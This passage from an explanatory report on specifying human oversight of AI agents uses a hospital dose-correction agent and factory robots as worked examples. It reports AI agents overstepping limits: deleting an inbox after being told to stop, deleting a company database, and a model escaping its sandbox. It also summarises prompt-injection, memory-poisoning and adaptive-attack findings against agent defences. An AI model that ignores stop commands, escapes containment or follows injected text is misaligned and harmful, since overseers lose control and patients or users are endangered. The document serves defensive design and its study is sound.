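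Anthropic also ran a direct test with 1,053 paid testers. Partway through a coding session, each tester saw one clearly dangerous command in place of an ordinary request. Only 143 (13.6%) refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts. The automatic check from the third tier blocked 937 of the same commands (89%). The testers were not working on their own projects, so they had less to lose than real users. Anthropic published the result to explain why it was making the automatic check the default. It still advises people to review high-stakes changes themselves on production systems, which include live medication databases.

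As a rough check based on these figures, suppose a reviewer who sees all 60 requests catches 5% of the dangerous ones, and a reviewer who sees only six catches 17% of the dangerous ones among them. The smaller gate then catches more only if those six include at least 29% of all the dangerous requests, and six picked at random would include about 10%. *Approve What, Exactly?* also concludes, from a simulation with assumed fatigue, that fewer prompts help only if the remaining ones are those that matter. Even if the six included every dangerous request, a reviewer as inattentive as the testers would miss 83% of them, so the gate cannot be the hospital's main defence against a fatal dose.

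Anthropic reports that 62% of users have at some point switched approval prompts off or clicked "don't ask again" for shell commands. In its February data, users with fewer than 50 sessions let Claude Code run without any approval in about 20% of sessions, and users with 750 sessions did so in over 40%. Over the same range of experience, the share of turns (a turn is one stretch of work by the agent) that users interrupted rose from 5% to about 9%. Anthropic interprets this as a move from approving each step to watching and intervening.

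That interpretation is plausible, but an interruption is not always a safety measure. Users most often interrupted to supply missing context or a correction (32% of interruptions), and another 17% of interruptions came from users who found Claude slow, stuck or excessive. Experienced users may also take on harder tasks that need more input. Anthropic adds that programmers can test an agent's output easily. Checking a dose takes as much expertise as setting it, and Anthropic says people may change their habits more slowly in work like that.

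Independent studies are smaller, but they also find that many people do not read prompts. In *Options, Not Clicks* (2026), 3 of 16 participants reported reading prompts carefully, and 13 used "Always Allow" just to dismiss them. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of agents mishandling files and found that problems with user review had contributed to 105. In 80, the user had switched to automatic approval. In 31, the prompt was uninformative, usually because it showed a command but not its effect. For example, a request to run "python3 setup.py" looks routine but does not show what the script will do.

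*Let the Agent Do It?* (Salerno, Gao and colleagues, 2026) reports on interviews with 18 software practitioners and a survey of 115. Practitioners examined requests more or less closely depending on their trust in the agent, the importance of the task and the time pressure. The paper concludes that a tool should not treat repeated approvals as a lasting preference, because the approvals may reflect fatigue. The hospital's approval tool should therefore have no "always allow" button for dose changes.

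### Boundaries that need no prompt

A technical boundary works whether or not anyone is paying attention. Anthropic's *Beyond permission prompts* (2025) reports that confining Claude Code to chosen folders and approved network addresses cut permission prompts by 84% in internal use. The same cut would leave the hospital's reviewer with about ten requests an hour. But the 84% does not measure how much harm the boundary prevented. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026) points out that a boundary helps only if someone has configured it correctly. Even then, it would not stop the agent from entering a wrong dose limit, because the agent is supposed to change the table that contains the limits.

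An automatic check can catch some mistakes of this kind. In an earlier evaluation, Anthropic's check wrongly blocked 0.4% of 10,000 ordinary actions and missed 17% of 52 real cases in which the agent had gone beyond its instructions. With so few cases, the true miss rate could be from about 9% to 30%. In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the check had detected the danger but treated a vague remark as consent. For example, a user who says "clean up the PR" has not agreed to overwrite the project's history. This is another reason for the hospital to require approval of the exact change.

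Rules that users set in advance did worse than separate approval of each action in an experiment with 113 people who had no software background. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, Yan (2026) had them supervise a simulated day of 18 agent actions, seven of which went beyond what the user had requested. One group was asked to approve each action separately. Another first chose "allow", "ask" or "never" for spending money, sending information, deleting things and reading private data.

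The rules cut the average number of prompts from 18.0 to 10.9, but the group with rules blocked 20.1 percentage points fewer of the unwanted actions (95% confidence interval 8.1 to 32.1). Its members had chosen "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules, so most decisions came back to them during the day. A person had approved 133 of the 148 unwanted actions that ran in this group. Yan compared whole designs, so the experiment can't show which feature caused the difference. But it suggests that the hospital gains little from a table with "after approval" in nearly every row.

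### How long a person needs to take over

A handover gives the person less warning than an approval request does, and often a harder problem. Driving researchers have measured handovers most. In a 2017 simulator study by Eriksson and Stanton, drivers needed between 1.9 and 25.7 seconds to take back control of an automated car when there was no emergency. Zhang and colleagues combined 129 studies in 2019 and found an average of about 2.7 seconds. At 30 metres per second, a car covers 81 metres in 2.7 seconds and 771 metres in 25.7 seconds.

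A requirement based on the average time would leave a large share of drivers without enough time. The average also combines urgent situations with calm ones, and drivers who were watching the road with drivers who were reading. The definition of when a handover ends also matters. In 2009, the autopilot of Air France flight 447 disconnected over the Atlantic after ice blocked the speed sensors. A pilot announced about a second later that he had the controls, but the crew never regained control of the aircraft in the remaining four minutes or so. A startled pilot may need even longer, a problem that the cockpit prototype FOCUS addresses.

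The writer should therefore specify who takes over, what they were doing beforehand, what they must have achieved by the end, and how often they must achieve it in time. For the hospital:

> In at least 19 of 20 unannounced night drills, the on-call engineer shall take no more than 20 minutes from the alert to correctly identify every record the agent has changed.

The 20-minute figure is invented, and the real one depends on how long wards can work with disputed records. The drill starts while the engineer is asleep because the hazard may also arise then.

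Pilots hand over control with an explicit exchange ("You have control", "I have control"), which the hospital can copy. Control should pass to the engineer only when the engineer accepts it in the approval tool, and the agent should write nothing while it waits. When control returns to the agent, the agent should reread the records, since the engineer may have changed them, and should not use any approval from before the handover.

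### If nobody takes over

Even a generous time limit fails if the person is ill or asleep. Under UN Regulation No. 157, on cars that keep their lane automatically, the car normally waits at least 10 seconds after asking the driver to take over. If the driver does not respond, it slows to a stop with its hazard lights on. Ten seconds would have been too short for the slowest drivers in Eriksson and Stanton's experiment, but the regulation does not rely on the driver responding. Stopping is only the least bad option, because a stationary car on a motorway is still in danger. An aircraft cannot stop in flight, so Garmin's Autoland system for small aircraft finds an airport and lands if the pilot does not respond.

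Claude Code has a simpler version of this. After the automatic check blocks three actions in a row, or 20 in a session, the agent stops and asks the user. If it is running where no one can answer, the process ends.

The hospital could specify these steps:

| Time since the alert | What happens if no one has accepted control |
| --- | --- |
| At once | The agent stops writing, and the screens mark the affected records as disputed. |
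| 15 minutes | The approval tool alerts the second on-call engineer. |
| 30 minutes | The tool alerts the duty pharmacist, who answers the wards' questions about disputed doses by phone. |
| Start of the day shift | The day team takes over. The agent stays stopped until an engineer restarts it. |

None of these steps gives the agent more authority. If silence counted as consent, the agent would have the most freedom when the fewest people were watching.

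### Stopping the agent

Yan recounts a case in which an agent began deleting messages from a safety researcher's real inbox, although she had told it to confirm before acting, and carried on when she told it to stop. A typed instruction goes to the model that is misbehaving, so a stop command should act on something outside the model. Under the hospital's draft requirement, the stop command already does this by ending the agent's access to the database within five seconds.

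Five seconds may still be too long, because an agent that writes 20 records a second can change 100 records before it loses access. To stay within the limit of 50 unchecked records, the database would have to restrict the agent to 10 writes a second.

In the taxonomy by Mavridou and colleagues, people keep the power to override a robot and to authorise its restart after a failure. The hospital has to decide which people hold each power. It could let any engineer, pharmacist or ward manager stop the agent, because a needless stop only delays repairs. Only the on-call engineer, who can check that the fault is gone, should be able to restart it.

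Work that is half finished when the agent is stopped needs its own rule. The machinery standard IEC 60204-1 distinguishes cutting a machine's power immediately from bringing it to a controlled stop first. The same distinction matters for the agent because cutting it off halfway through a batch could leave a medicine with a mix of old and new units. Databases can prevent this with a transaction, a group of writes that take effect together or not at all.

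> The database shall write each approved change as one transaction. When an authorised person stops the agent, the database shall end the agent's write access within five seconds, undo any unfinished transaction and cancel all unused approvals. Records awaiting correction shall stay marked as disputed. The approval tool shall list every message the agent has already sent about the change.

The marks are needed because undoing a correction restores the faulty value. An email to a supplier cannot be recalled through the database, so the list of messages is needed too. A tester can stop the agent at several points in a change to 640 records and check that ward staff see either all the old values or all the new ones.

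A reviewer may also want to reject an approach without stopping the agent. Claude Code usually looks for another route after an action is blocked, which helps if only the method was wrong. But if a pharmacist has rejected a dose limit as dangerous, the agent must not reach the same value by creating a new record and merging it with the old one. Salerno and colleagues recommend letting users distinguish between rejecting an action and a whole approach. For doses, the safer default is to apply a rejection to the value, however the agent tries to enter it.

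### Finding responsibility gaps

Even with these rules on who may act, someone may hold a responsibility that they cannot fulfil. Mao and colleagues define a responsibility gap as a situation in which no person can appropriately be held to account for what an AI system does. In their view, at least one person with both decisive control over the outcome and an informed understanding of it must be accountable. An AI model cannot meet this condition because it has no awareness of what it produces.

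Their method looks for gaps where the system and the people meet. The analyst describes how the AI component works in the system, such as an agent that carries out a workflow, and then the roles that people have, such as operator, supervisor or auditor. Comparing the two reveals responsibilities that are missing, ambiguous, conflicting or untraceable. The analyst derives an oversight requirement from each gap, using an established requirements method, and records the reasoning in a table. Three rows for the hospital might be:

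| What the system does | Person's role | Gap | Oversight requirement |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| The agent drafts a dose correction | The engineer approves it | The engineer has control but does not understand the dose | A pharmacist shall approve every dose change |
| The agent merges duplicates alone | The engineer supervises | The engineer understands merges but learns of them too late | The tool shall list each night's merges and let the engineer undo any of them |
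| The supplier replaces the agent's model | none | Hospital and supplier each assume that the other has tested it | The agent shall not write until a named engineer has accepted the new model |

The last row shows an advantage over starting from hazards alone, because an analyst who asks about roles notices when nobody has one.

In the user study, the new method scored higher on six of seven measures than an established goal-oriented method, which derives requirements from what the people involved want the system to achieve. Its lead was largest in consistency and traceability. However, the participants were mostly students, and the ratings concern the quality of the documents. No one has yet tested whether the resulting requirements help people supervise an AI.

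### Does approval secure accountability or shift blame?

Some people value approval gates mainly because they identify who is responsible. A reviewer whose name goes into the log has a reason to read carefully and the authority to refuse. If a patient is harmed, the family and the hospital know whom to ask. Without a gate, the hospital may be unable to say who was responsible, as happened when a Swedish broadcaster lost a finished season and blamed only "the human factor".

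Critics reply that the named person may have had no real control. In 2016, the anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish introduced the term "moral crumple zone" for a person who takes the blame when an automated system fails, as the front of a car absorbs the force of a crash. One of her examples is the crash of Air France 447. In a later case, a self-driving test car operated by Uber killed a pedestrian in Arizona in 2018. The safety driver pleaded guilty to endangerment, but prosecutors did not charge the company. She was partly at fault because she had been looking at her phone, but federal investigators also criticised Uber for supervising its drivers poorly and doing too little about the complacency that automation causes.

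Yan's experiment shows why a log of approvals can mislead. Users approved 133 of the 148 unwanted actions (90%), so someone reading the log would attribute those actions to them. But the people who were asked to approve each action separately blocked considerably more, so the product's design, in which users had no say, evidently affected how many unwanted actions they let through.

Anthropic argues that regulators should not require people to approve every action, because such a requirement creates friction without necessarily making anyone safer. The company has a commercial interest in agents that need fewer approvals, but its argument fits the evidence on late-session prompts. The argument does not establish who is accountable for actions that nobody approves.

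The two conditions that Mao and colleagues set, control and understanding, help to decide between these views. A pharmacist who sees one highlighted dose, has time to check it and can refuse without a penalty meets both. An engineer with 60 requests an hour meets neither, and an approval from that engineer mostly shows that the hospital set the load too high. The specification can make this visible:

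> For each approval, the log shall record how long the reviewer had the draft open and how many requests the reviewer had already handled that shift. The manager who sets the reviewers' workload shall investigate and answer for any harm that follows an approval beyond the limit of ten requests.

This makes a person who controls staffing responsible for its consequences. However, a draft can be open on the screen while nobody reads it, and reviewers may experience the timing as surveillance, which adds to the strain that the hospital wants to prevent. A specification also cannot settle legal liability, which the courts decide.

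A reviewer with enough time, knowledge and authority can still make an understandable mistake, and perhaps nobody deserves blame for it. Culpability is only one of the four responsibility gaps that Mao and colleagues list; the others are in moral accountability, public accountability and active responsibility. Even when nobody is culpable, the hospital can name one person who must explain to the patient what happened and another who must change the system before it happens again.

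## Protecting the system and its users against attack

The hospital's rules on who may act assume that fault reports are genuine and that pharmacists see the actual change they are approving. An attacker will try to make one of these assumptions false. The guidance that six cyber security agencies published in May 2026 offers more specific controls for software agents than Article 15 of the EU AI Act does. So does a list of ten risks from OWASP, a non-profit organisation for software security.

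### What an attacker can target

According to OWASP (2025), more than 100 experts, researchers and practitioners helped to write the list, which appeared in December 2025. Eight of its ten entries can be grouped by the attacker's target.

| Target | OWASP entries | Example at the hospital |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Inputs | goal hijack (ASI01), insecure messages between agents (ASI07) | Text in a fault report steers the agent's draft. |
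| Tools and credentials | tool misuse (ASI02), identity and privilege abuse (ASI03), unexpected code execution (ASI05) | A thief uses the agent's access token to change records. |
| Memory | memory and context poisoning (ASI06) | Text from Monday's report affects Thursday's drafts. |
| Suppliers | supply chain vulnerabilities (ASI04) | An updated tool sends copies of fault reports to an outsider. |
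| The person's trust | human-agent trust exploitation (ASI09) | A convincing explanation leads a pharmacist to approve a harmful dose. |

The other two entries, cascading failures (ASI08) and rogue agents (ASI10), can happen without an attacker. *OWASP Top 10 for Agentic Applications* (Sotiropoulos, Katz and Del Rosario, 2025), the article that launched the list, gives Replit's agent accidentally deleting a database as its example of a rogue agent. A writer should therefore include both entries in the hazard analysis as well.

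Sotiropoulos and colleagues write that none of the ten risks is theoretical, but they name an incident for only six. Human trust is one of the four without an incident. Better evidence for that risk comes from the experiments in which radiologists and other doctors accepted wrong advice, although no attacker was involved. The article also gives no frequencies, so readers cannot use the list to estimate which attack is most likely.

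Attackers can also target a robot's inputs. The Royal Society (2026) describes altered images that look unchanged to people but that an AI classifier misreads, and notes that all classifiers seem to be susceptible. At the car door, such an input could hide a worker's hand from the vision component. The safety-rated scanner does not use the camera's pictures, so it would still slow the arm. This protection depends on keeping the scanner separate from the vision component, because an attacker who can reach both over one network could disable both.

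### Identity and access

The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners recommend giving each agent its own identity, with its own cryptographic keys or certificates. The operator keeps a register of these identities and refuses access to any agent or key not listed in it. If three agents at the hospital shared one account, the log could not show which of them had changed a record, and the engineer could not cut off one without stopping all three.

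The agencies also want credentials that expire when a job ends, in place of permanent ones, and a fresh check of identity and permission at every request. The token that an agent used to delete PocketOS's database would have failed on both counts. But a short life alone does not limit the damage much. At the hospital's maximum of ten writes a second, a thief with a ten-minute credential could attempt 6,000 changes. The credential also has to be narrow:

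> For any change that needs approval, the agent shall have no standing right to write to the live database. Once a pharmacist has approved the change, the database shall issue a credential that permits only that change, works once and expires after 60 seconds.

A tester can check the credential by trying it on another record, a second time, and after 61 seconds, all of which should fail. The 60-second limit is invented. Merging duplicates and marking limits as disputed need no approval, so the agent can hold a separate credential that permits only those two actions.

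Least privilege has a weakness when one program acts for many people. A nurse is allowed to report a wrong dose limit but not to change it. If the agent can change it, someone using a nurse's login may be able to do so through the agent. Security engineers call such an agent a confused deputy, meaning a trusted program that misuses its authority on behalf of someone who lacks it. TechRepublic's *OWASP Drops First AI Agent Risk List* describes a related problem under ASI03, in which agents unintentionally reuse or leak inherited access. The one-use credential helps because the authority to change a dose comes from the pharmacist's approval, not from the report or the agent's own account.

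Isolation limits what the agent can reach if these controls fail. The hospital can run the agent on a machine with no route to the internet. The agencies add that agents should have no write access to logs. OpenAI's long-running model found a way out of its sandbox within an hour, so a specification should require more than one barrier. The hospital's firewall should block outside connections even if the agent escapes from its own machine.

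### How well prompt injection defences hold

Databases had a similar problem decades ago, when text typed into a web form could run as a command. Programmers solved it by sending the command and the data separately, so that the database never runs the data as a command. Language models have no equivalent separation, because the developer's instructions, the user's request and the fault report all reach the model as one sequence of text. The model has only a learned tendency to treat some parts as more authoritative than others.

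The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners recommend setting a clear order of priority for instructions, checking every input, and using filters to detect malicious instructions. They write that such controls can "partially mitigate" many common risks, but give no measurements. Researchers have measured several defences, and the results depend heavily on how hard the attacker tries.

AgentDojo, a benchmark that Debenedetti and colleagues released in 2024, has 97 tasks in simulated settings such as email and banking, and 629 security tests. Attacks written in advance succeeded against the best agents in less than 25% of cases. Adding a detector reduced this to 8%. In January 2025 the US AI Safety Institute used the same benchmark to test an agent built on Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The strongest existing attack succeeded in 11% of cases, while the strongest attack that the testers developed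 for the test succeeded in 81%.

*The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) reports a similar result for 12 published defences against prompt injection and related attacks. Most had near-zero attack success rates in their original evaluations. When the researchers adapted their attacks to each defence, the attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of them. The researchers had expertise and many attempts, which a thief with a ward login may not have. Still, a supplier's figure for attack success means little unless the testers were free to adapt their attacks to the defence.

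Some products resist attacks better. Anthropic reported in November 2025 that an in-house attacker, which adapted its attempts, succeeded in about 1% of its attacks against a browser agent built on Claude Opus 4.5. The company described the remaining risk as meaningful. All these figures are from 2024 and 2025, and suppliers have since replaced the models, so the hospital would have to repeat such tests on its own agent.

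Even a low rate can add up. If each attempt succeeds with probability p, independently of the others, the chance that at least one of n attempts succeeds is

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

With p = 1%, an attacker who files 200 reports has about an 87% chance of success. If the hospital accepts only five reports a night from each account, an attacker with one stolen login has about a 5% chance a night. Real attempts are not independent. In the US AI Safety Institute's tests, repeating attacks 25 times raised the average success rate from 57% to 80%. The rate stayed below the formula's prediction of almost 100%, apparently because some targets resisted however often the testers tried. The formula tends to overstate what repetition achieves, but it leaves out what an attacker learns from each failure.

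### Limiting what malicious text can do

Some malicious text will get past any filter, so the design should limit what that text can do. Debenedetti, Shumailov and colleagues tested CaMeL, one such design, in *Defeating Prompt Injections by Design* (2025). One model turns the user's request into a program before it reads any untrusted text. A second model, which has no tools, reads the untrusted text and returns values for the program to use. The software that runs the program records where each value came from and blocks any tool call that breaks a rule about how values from that source may be used.

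With this protection, the agent completed 77% of AgentDojo's tasks, compared with 84% for an unprotected agent. The security guarantee does not depend on recognising an attack. However, someone has to write the rules, and malicious text can still make the second model return a false value.

The hospital can use a simpler version because all its reports concern the same database. A reading model receives the fault report but can only choose one of eight fault types, such as "missing unit" or "wrong dose limit". A drafting program receives this choice and the medicine that the reporter selected from a list, but never the report's text. It takes the correct value from the pharmacists' reference list. The agencies also recommend dividing work among agents with separate roles, such as "Reader" and "Actuator".

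> The reading model shall return one of eight fault types and nothing else. The drafting program shall receive no free text from a fault report. If no fault type applies, the system shall pass the report to a pharmacist.

The reading model can now produce only eight results for each medicine, whatever the text contains. A tester can feed all eight into the drafting program and check what each would do, without thinking of every possible attack. The table applies this design to a malicious report from someone with a stolen ward login.

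| What the text is meant to achieve | What limits it | What remains possible |
| --- | --- | --- |
| a higher dose limit | The value comes from the reference list. | A wrong entry in the list would pass into the draft. |
| changes to other medicines | The database rejects changes to any medicine the reporter did not select. | The attacker can select another medicine in another report. |
| closing a genuine report as a duplicate | The system may link two reports but not close either. | Pharmacists have more reports to read. |
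| delaying an urgent correction | The approval tool starts the clock when the report arrives. | A flood of reports can still use up the reviewers' time. |
| sending patient details to an outsider | The reading model has no outside connection and returns no text. | Staff with access to the report can still read them. |

The design makes the system somewhat less flexible. A nurse may describe an unusual fault in detail, but the system will pass it to a person if it fits none of the eight types. The hospital also may not need an agent for dose corrections, because once the value comes from a list, an ordinary program can write the draft and the language model only sorts the reports.

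The agencies also recommend a second agent that checks each new task against policy. This may catch ordinary mistakes, but if the second agent reads the same malicious text as the first, it may be misled too. The hospital should therefore give the second agent only the fault type and the draft.

### Memory, suppliers and logs

An agent that keeps notes between tasks can carry malicious text from one night to the next. Sotiropoulos and colleagues write that poisoned memory changed agents' behaviour long after the first interaction. The simplest requirement is that the agent shall start each report with no memory of earlier ones. If the hospital wants it to learn from past faults, a pharmacist can maintain a list of lessons that the agent can read but not edit. A tester can copy the agent's stored files before and after it handles a batch of hostile reports and check that the two copies are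 identical.

Suppliers can introduce a weakness that the hospital never sees. The agencies recommend keeping a list of approved tools and versions, and an inventory of the components in each product. They also warn that agents choose tools partly by their descriptions and more often pick those described persuasively, so descriptions should follow a standard, neutral format. The hospital could require the agent to run only versions whose digital signatures match the approved list. A signature shows who issued the software and that nobody has altered it since, but an attacker among the supplier's own developers could have tampered with it before it was signed, so the network limits should apply to approved tools as well.

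If an attack succeeds, the hospital needs records that the attacker could not rewrite. One method links the log entries together. Each entry eᵢ receives a fingerprint hᵢ, a short value that a program calculates from the entry and from the fingerprint before it:

hᵢ = H(eᵢ, hᵢ₋₁)

H is a function for which nobody can feasibly find two inputs with the same result. If an attacker alters entry 40 in a log of 100, every fingerprint from the 40th onwards changes. An attacker who controls the whole log could recalculate them all, so the hospital has to copy the latest fingerprint regularly to a place the attacker cannot reach. If it does this every hour, an attacker could rewrite at most the last hour of entries without detection.

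The database and the approval tool shall write the log, and the agent shall have no access to it. The log shall send its latest fingerprint to a separately administered system every hour.

This makes tampering visible but does not stop an attacker from destroying the log, so the hospital also needs a copy of the entries. The agencies would have a person review any request to delete entries.

### Approval displays that an attacker cannot rewrite

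A false claim of urgency, a confident explanation or an assurance that somebody else has already agreed can mislead people into approving a harmful action. In *Preventing Human-Agent Trust Exploitation in AI Agents*, the developer Velida reports that OWASP gives nine guidelines for its entry on human-agent trust, and describes applying them to an agent that answers questions about his own health data. The guidelines include confirmation in several steps before a risky action, tamper-proof logs, a way to report suspicious behaviour, visual cues such as "low certainty", and a plain-language summary of the risk, not written by the model. SecureFlag, a training company, would require multi-step approval for payments, deletions and changes of access rights.

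The guideline about the risk summary matters most for the hospital. A model that has followed malicious text may also describe its action in a way that helps the attacker, and its stated confidence is then no more reliable than its description. More confirmation steps would not help if the pharmacist reads the same false summary each time. Velida wrote the warning in his application himself, so the model cannot alter it, but the warning is the same for every answer and a pharmacist needs to know what this particular change will do.

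The display should therefore come from the action itself:

The approval tool shall build its display from the change waiting in the database and show no text written by the agent. The pharmacist's approval shall be tied to a fingerprint of that change, and the database shall execute a change only if its fingerprint matches an unused approval. The tool shall calculate the ratio of the new dose limit to the old one and display it beside both values.

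To check that the approval screen shows the actual change, a tester makes the agent describe a harmless spelling correction while the pending change raises a dose limit tenfold. The pharmacist's screen should show the old limit, the new limit and "10 times higher". To check the fingerprint, the tester alters one digit of the change after approval and confirms that the database refuses it.

The hospital earlier required the tool to display the passage of the fault report that supports each change. That requirement needs revising because an attacker may have written the passage. The passage is still useful to the pharmacist, so the tool should copy it directly from the stored report and show it as an unformatted quotation, marked "unverified" and with the name of the account that sent it. A claim in the passage that a colleague has agreed does not count unless the approval log contains that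 colleague's own approval.

The usefulness of a truthful display still depends on the person reading it. Velida's project has a single user and does not test whether people make better decisions. His agent can only read data, so it never asks him to approve a change. In its quarterly trial, the hospital can include some drafts with misleading supporting text to test whether pharmacists check the values or rely on the quotation.

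### Collaborative robots under attack

False displays are also dangerous for people working beside robots. *Challenges in the Safety-Security Co-Assurance of Collaborative Industrial Robots* (Gleirscher, Johnson and colleagues, 2020) lists five classes of attack described by the security company Trend Micro. An attacker might alter the control loop's settings, the calibration, the production program, the robot's actual state or the state that the user perceives. All five can compromise safety. If an attacker alters the perceived state, a worker might reach into the cell because a screen falsely shows that the arm has stopped. The factory could require a status light that takes its signal directly from the safety controller, so that software on the factory network cannot change it.

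Gleirscher and colleagues knew of no published research specifically about the security of collaborative robots. They argue that ordinary office security suits these robots poorly, partly because most systems check a person's identity only once, at the start of a session. If a trained worker logs in and walks away, an untrained colleague can take over the robot with the first worker's permissions. The group was therefore studying ways to confirm identity continuously, from the forces a worker applies to the robot, hand movements, eye movements or heart signals.

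Continuous checks would also let the factory enforce other rules, such as training for a given task or a maximum shift length. But they collect intimate data, and Gleirscher and colleagues expect that employers will need workers' informed consent. The checks may also fail in practice, for example if arc welding disrupts a wireless sensor. If the system then mistakes a legitimate worker for an intruder, it should refuse new tasks but keep the protective functions running, since the person is still next to the arm.

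### When safety and security conflict

Safety and security conflict most clearly over the emergency stop. Anyone near the arm should be able to stop it at once for safety, including a visitor with no account, yet security requires that nobody control the arm without proving who they are. Both requirements are reasonable, but a single rule for all commands would violate one of them.

The factory can decide which commands need authentication based on their effect and where they come from. A wired button beside the cell needs no login, because it can only stop the arm. A stop command sent over the network needs authentication, because an outsider could otherwise halt the whole line from anywhere. Restarting the arm, raising its speed or changing its program always needs authentication.

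> The emergency stop button shall work without a login and without the factory network. The controller shall reject every remote command that does not come from an authenticated user. After a stop, the arm shall restart only when an authorised worker outside the cell has confirmed that nobody is inside.

A visitor can still stop production for no good reason. The factory can accept this only if the stop leaves the arm in a safe state, so the stop must also release any pressure on a person's hand.

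Urgent software patches are harder to handle. A flaw in the robot's controller may let an attacker in, so the security team wants to install the patch today. But the safety approval relies on measurements made with the old software, so the patch can invalidate the approval. In the worked example for the separation distance, a patch that adds 0.05 seconds to the reaction time would increase the required distance from 1.09 to 1.22 metres. The robot would seem to work normally, but the old distance would be too short.

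Gleirscher and colleagues write that people rarely consider the safety implications of patches. They also raise the case in which somebody has published a flaw and no patch exists yet. A supplier may deliver the patch only as a finished program, so the factory cannot inspect what changed. In either case the factory needs a temporary state that is acceptable to both teams:

> The factory shall disconnect the cell from the network or stop the cell within one hour of a warning that an attacker could exploit the controller over the network. After any change to the controller's software, the arm shall not work beside people until the integrator has repeated the stopping tests and confirmed the separation distance.

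Disconnecting the cell blocks remote attackers without changing the approved software. But staff then have to load production orders by hand, and it doesn't stop an attacker in the building. The factory can make these conflicts rarer by buying a robot whose safety functions run on a separate controller. Patches to the networked software then leave most of the safety evidence valid, if the integrator can show that the two are independent.

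The hospital has an easier choice if the flaw is in its agent. It can stop the agent, let engineers repair faults by hand and install the patch after testing. It cannot stop the database in the same way, because wards need doses at all hours. Other conflicts also need a rule:

| Conflict | Possible settlement |
| --- | --- |
| Locking an account after failed logins may shut out the engineer who has to undo a dangerous change. | An emergency account can restore earlier records and mark limits as disputed, but do nothing else. Every use alerts a second person. |
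| Access rules may hide information that someone needs to keep a patient or worker safe. | The person can open it by entering a reason, which the log records for later review. |
| A permanent log would also keep patient details permanently. | The log holds only a fingerprint of the report. The text is in a separate store from which the hospital can delete it. |
| Writing to the log may delay an urgent action. | A robot's stop never waits for the log. The hospital's database refuses any change that it cannot log. |

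The second and fourth rows are based on warnings from Gleirscher and colleagues that access control can block data essential to safety and that logging can slow or even halt critical services. The settlements in the fourth row differ because a delayed stop can injure a worker immediately, while a delayed correction leaves a record that wards already know is disputed.

### Settling a conflict and recording the decision

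Safety and security teams often cannot compare their risk scores because they calculate them differently. Safety engineers traditionally multiply a hazard's likelihood by its severity. For security, Gleirscher and colleagues give a formula that multiplies threat and access by a group of effects that includes business impact and confidentiality. The hospital can avoid comparing scores by asking both teams which entries on its list of adverse consequences each option would affect. An option that exposes patients to a wrong dose (C1) is then worse than one that delays repairs until morning (C9), whichever team proposed it.

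The teams also need set times to make decisions. Gleirscher and colleagues describe a framework in which safety and security specialists work separately but meet at agreed synchronisation points to exchange information and settle trade-offs. These meetings should take place when the design is reasonably stable. Discussing the general plan is not enough, because a requirement that seems safe in the plan may become unsafe when it is implemented. For example, encrypting a robot's signals may delay the stop command.

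Another option is full integration, in which one team analyses both safety and security risks. This would find some conflicts earlier, but few people have expertise in both. Gleirscher and colleagues do not test which arrangement leads to fewer accidents or breaches. Progress has been slow, and McDermid (2025), in *AI Safety and Security*, still finds that the two disciplines "have not been well integrated".

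Each decision needs a record that a later reader can understand. For the emergency stop, it might contain the following:

| Item | Entry |
| --- | --- |
| Conflict | Anyone nearby must be able to stop the arm, but only authenticated users may control it. |
| Consequences at stake | a crushed hand; a halted production line |
| Options rejected | login for every command; no login for any stop, including remote ones |
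| Decision | no login at the wired button; login for all remote commands and for restarting |
| Accepted risk | A visitor can halt the line without cause. |
| Assumption | Stopping the arm releases any pressure on a person. |
| Decided by | the safety engineer and the security engineer, or the plant manager if they disagree |
| Review when | someone changes the network, the tool or the controller's software |

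Both assurance cases should refer to this record by its number. If the factory later fits a gripper that keeps its hold when the power fails, the assumption becomes false, and the safety engineer can see that the security team relied on it too. The review condition also prevents a temporary measure from becoming permanent. A factory that disconnects a cell while waiting for a patch should record who will reconnect it and which tests must come first. Otherwise, the next shift may plug the cable back in to collect its production orders.

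## Testing the requirements and keeping them met in use

Many of the hospital's requirements already have a test, such as submitting an expired approval or stopping the agent halfway through a batch. These tests mostly examine the software. Patient safety also depends on how pharmacists use the software, including after months of routine, and the hospital needs other methods to check that.

### Why the parts can pass and the pair fail

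Suppose the supplier tests the agent and finds 20 wrong drafts in 1,000. The hospital separately tests its approval tool with invented errors, mostly tenfold doses, and reviewers reject 90% of them. From these results, the hospital would expect 2 wrong drafts in 1,000 to get through. But half of the agent's real errors might resemble the levothyroxine case, a wrong unit hidden among correct records. If reviewers miss 60% of those 10 drafts and 10% of the other 10, 7 wrong drafts get through. Both tests were accurate, but the estimate was too low because many of the agent's errors are of a kind that reviewers often miss.

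*Beyond single-channel agentic benchmarking* (2026) calls such correlated errors the most dangerous case. It recommends measuring how likely the person and the AI together are to detect a problem, rather than how accurate each is alone. It also predicts that the errors of an AI that only advises will be largely unrelated to people's lapses of attention. The radiologists who accepted wrong suggestions give reason to doubt this.

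An agent's accuracy also doesn't indicate how much supervision it needs. In *READY or Not*, Chatrath, Zhu and colleagues (2026) ran 16 agents on 750 clinical audits, in which an agent reads a patient's record and answers a question such as whether a scan was followed by kidney injury. For each agent, they looked for the rule that would send the fewest answers to a clinician while meeting a target for overall reliability, then tested that rule unchanged on held-back cases. Two agents were almost equally accurate on their own (72.8% and 72.5%), but to reach a target of 76%, the first needed human review of 39.2% of its answers and the second 29.6%.

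The hospital can copy the procedure by using one quarter's drafts to choose its review limits and the next quarter's to test them. The figures are less useful to it, because a target of 76% is far too low for doses and the method needs an assumption about how well clinicians review. Chatrath and most of her colleagues work for Scale AI, which sells evaluation services.

### Inspection and simulated users

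An inspector can check some requirements without running the system. The database's permissions show whether the agent has standing write access, and the approval tool's settings show whether it has an "always allow" button. Inspection cannot show whether pharmacists read what the tool displays.

Testers can then cause failures deliberately. They might take the reference list offline to test safety, or play the attacker to test security. This works well for rules that ordinary software enforces, because each case has one correct result, but less well for the agent's own choices. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) points out that nobody can list every sequence of actions open to an agent that works without step-by-step instructions.

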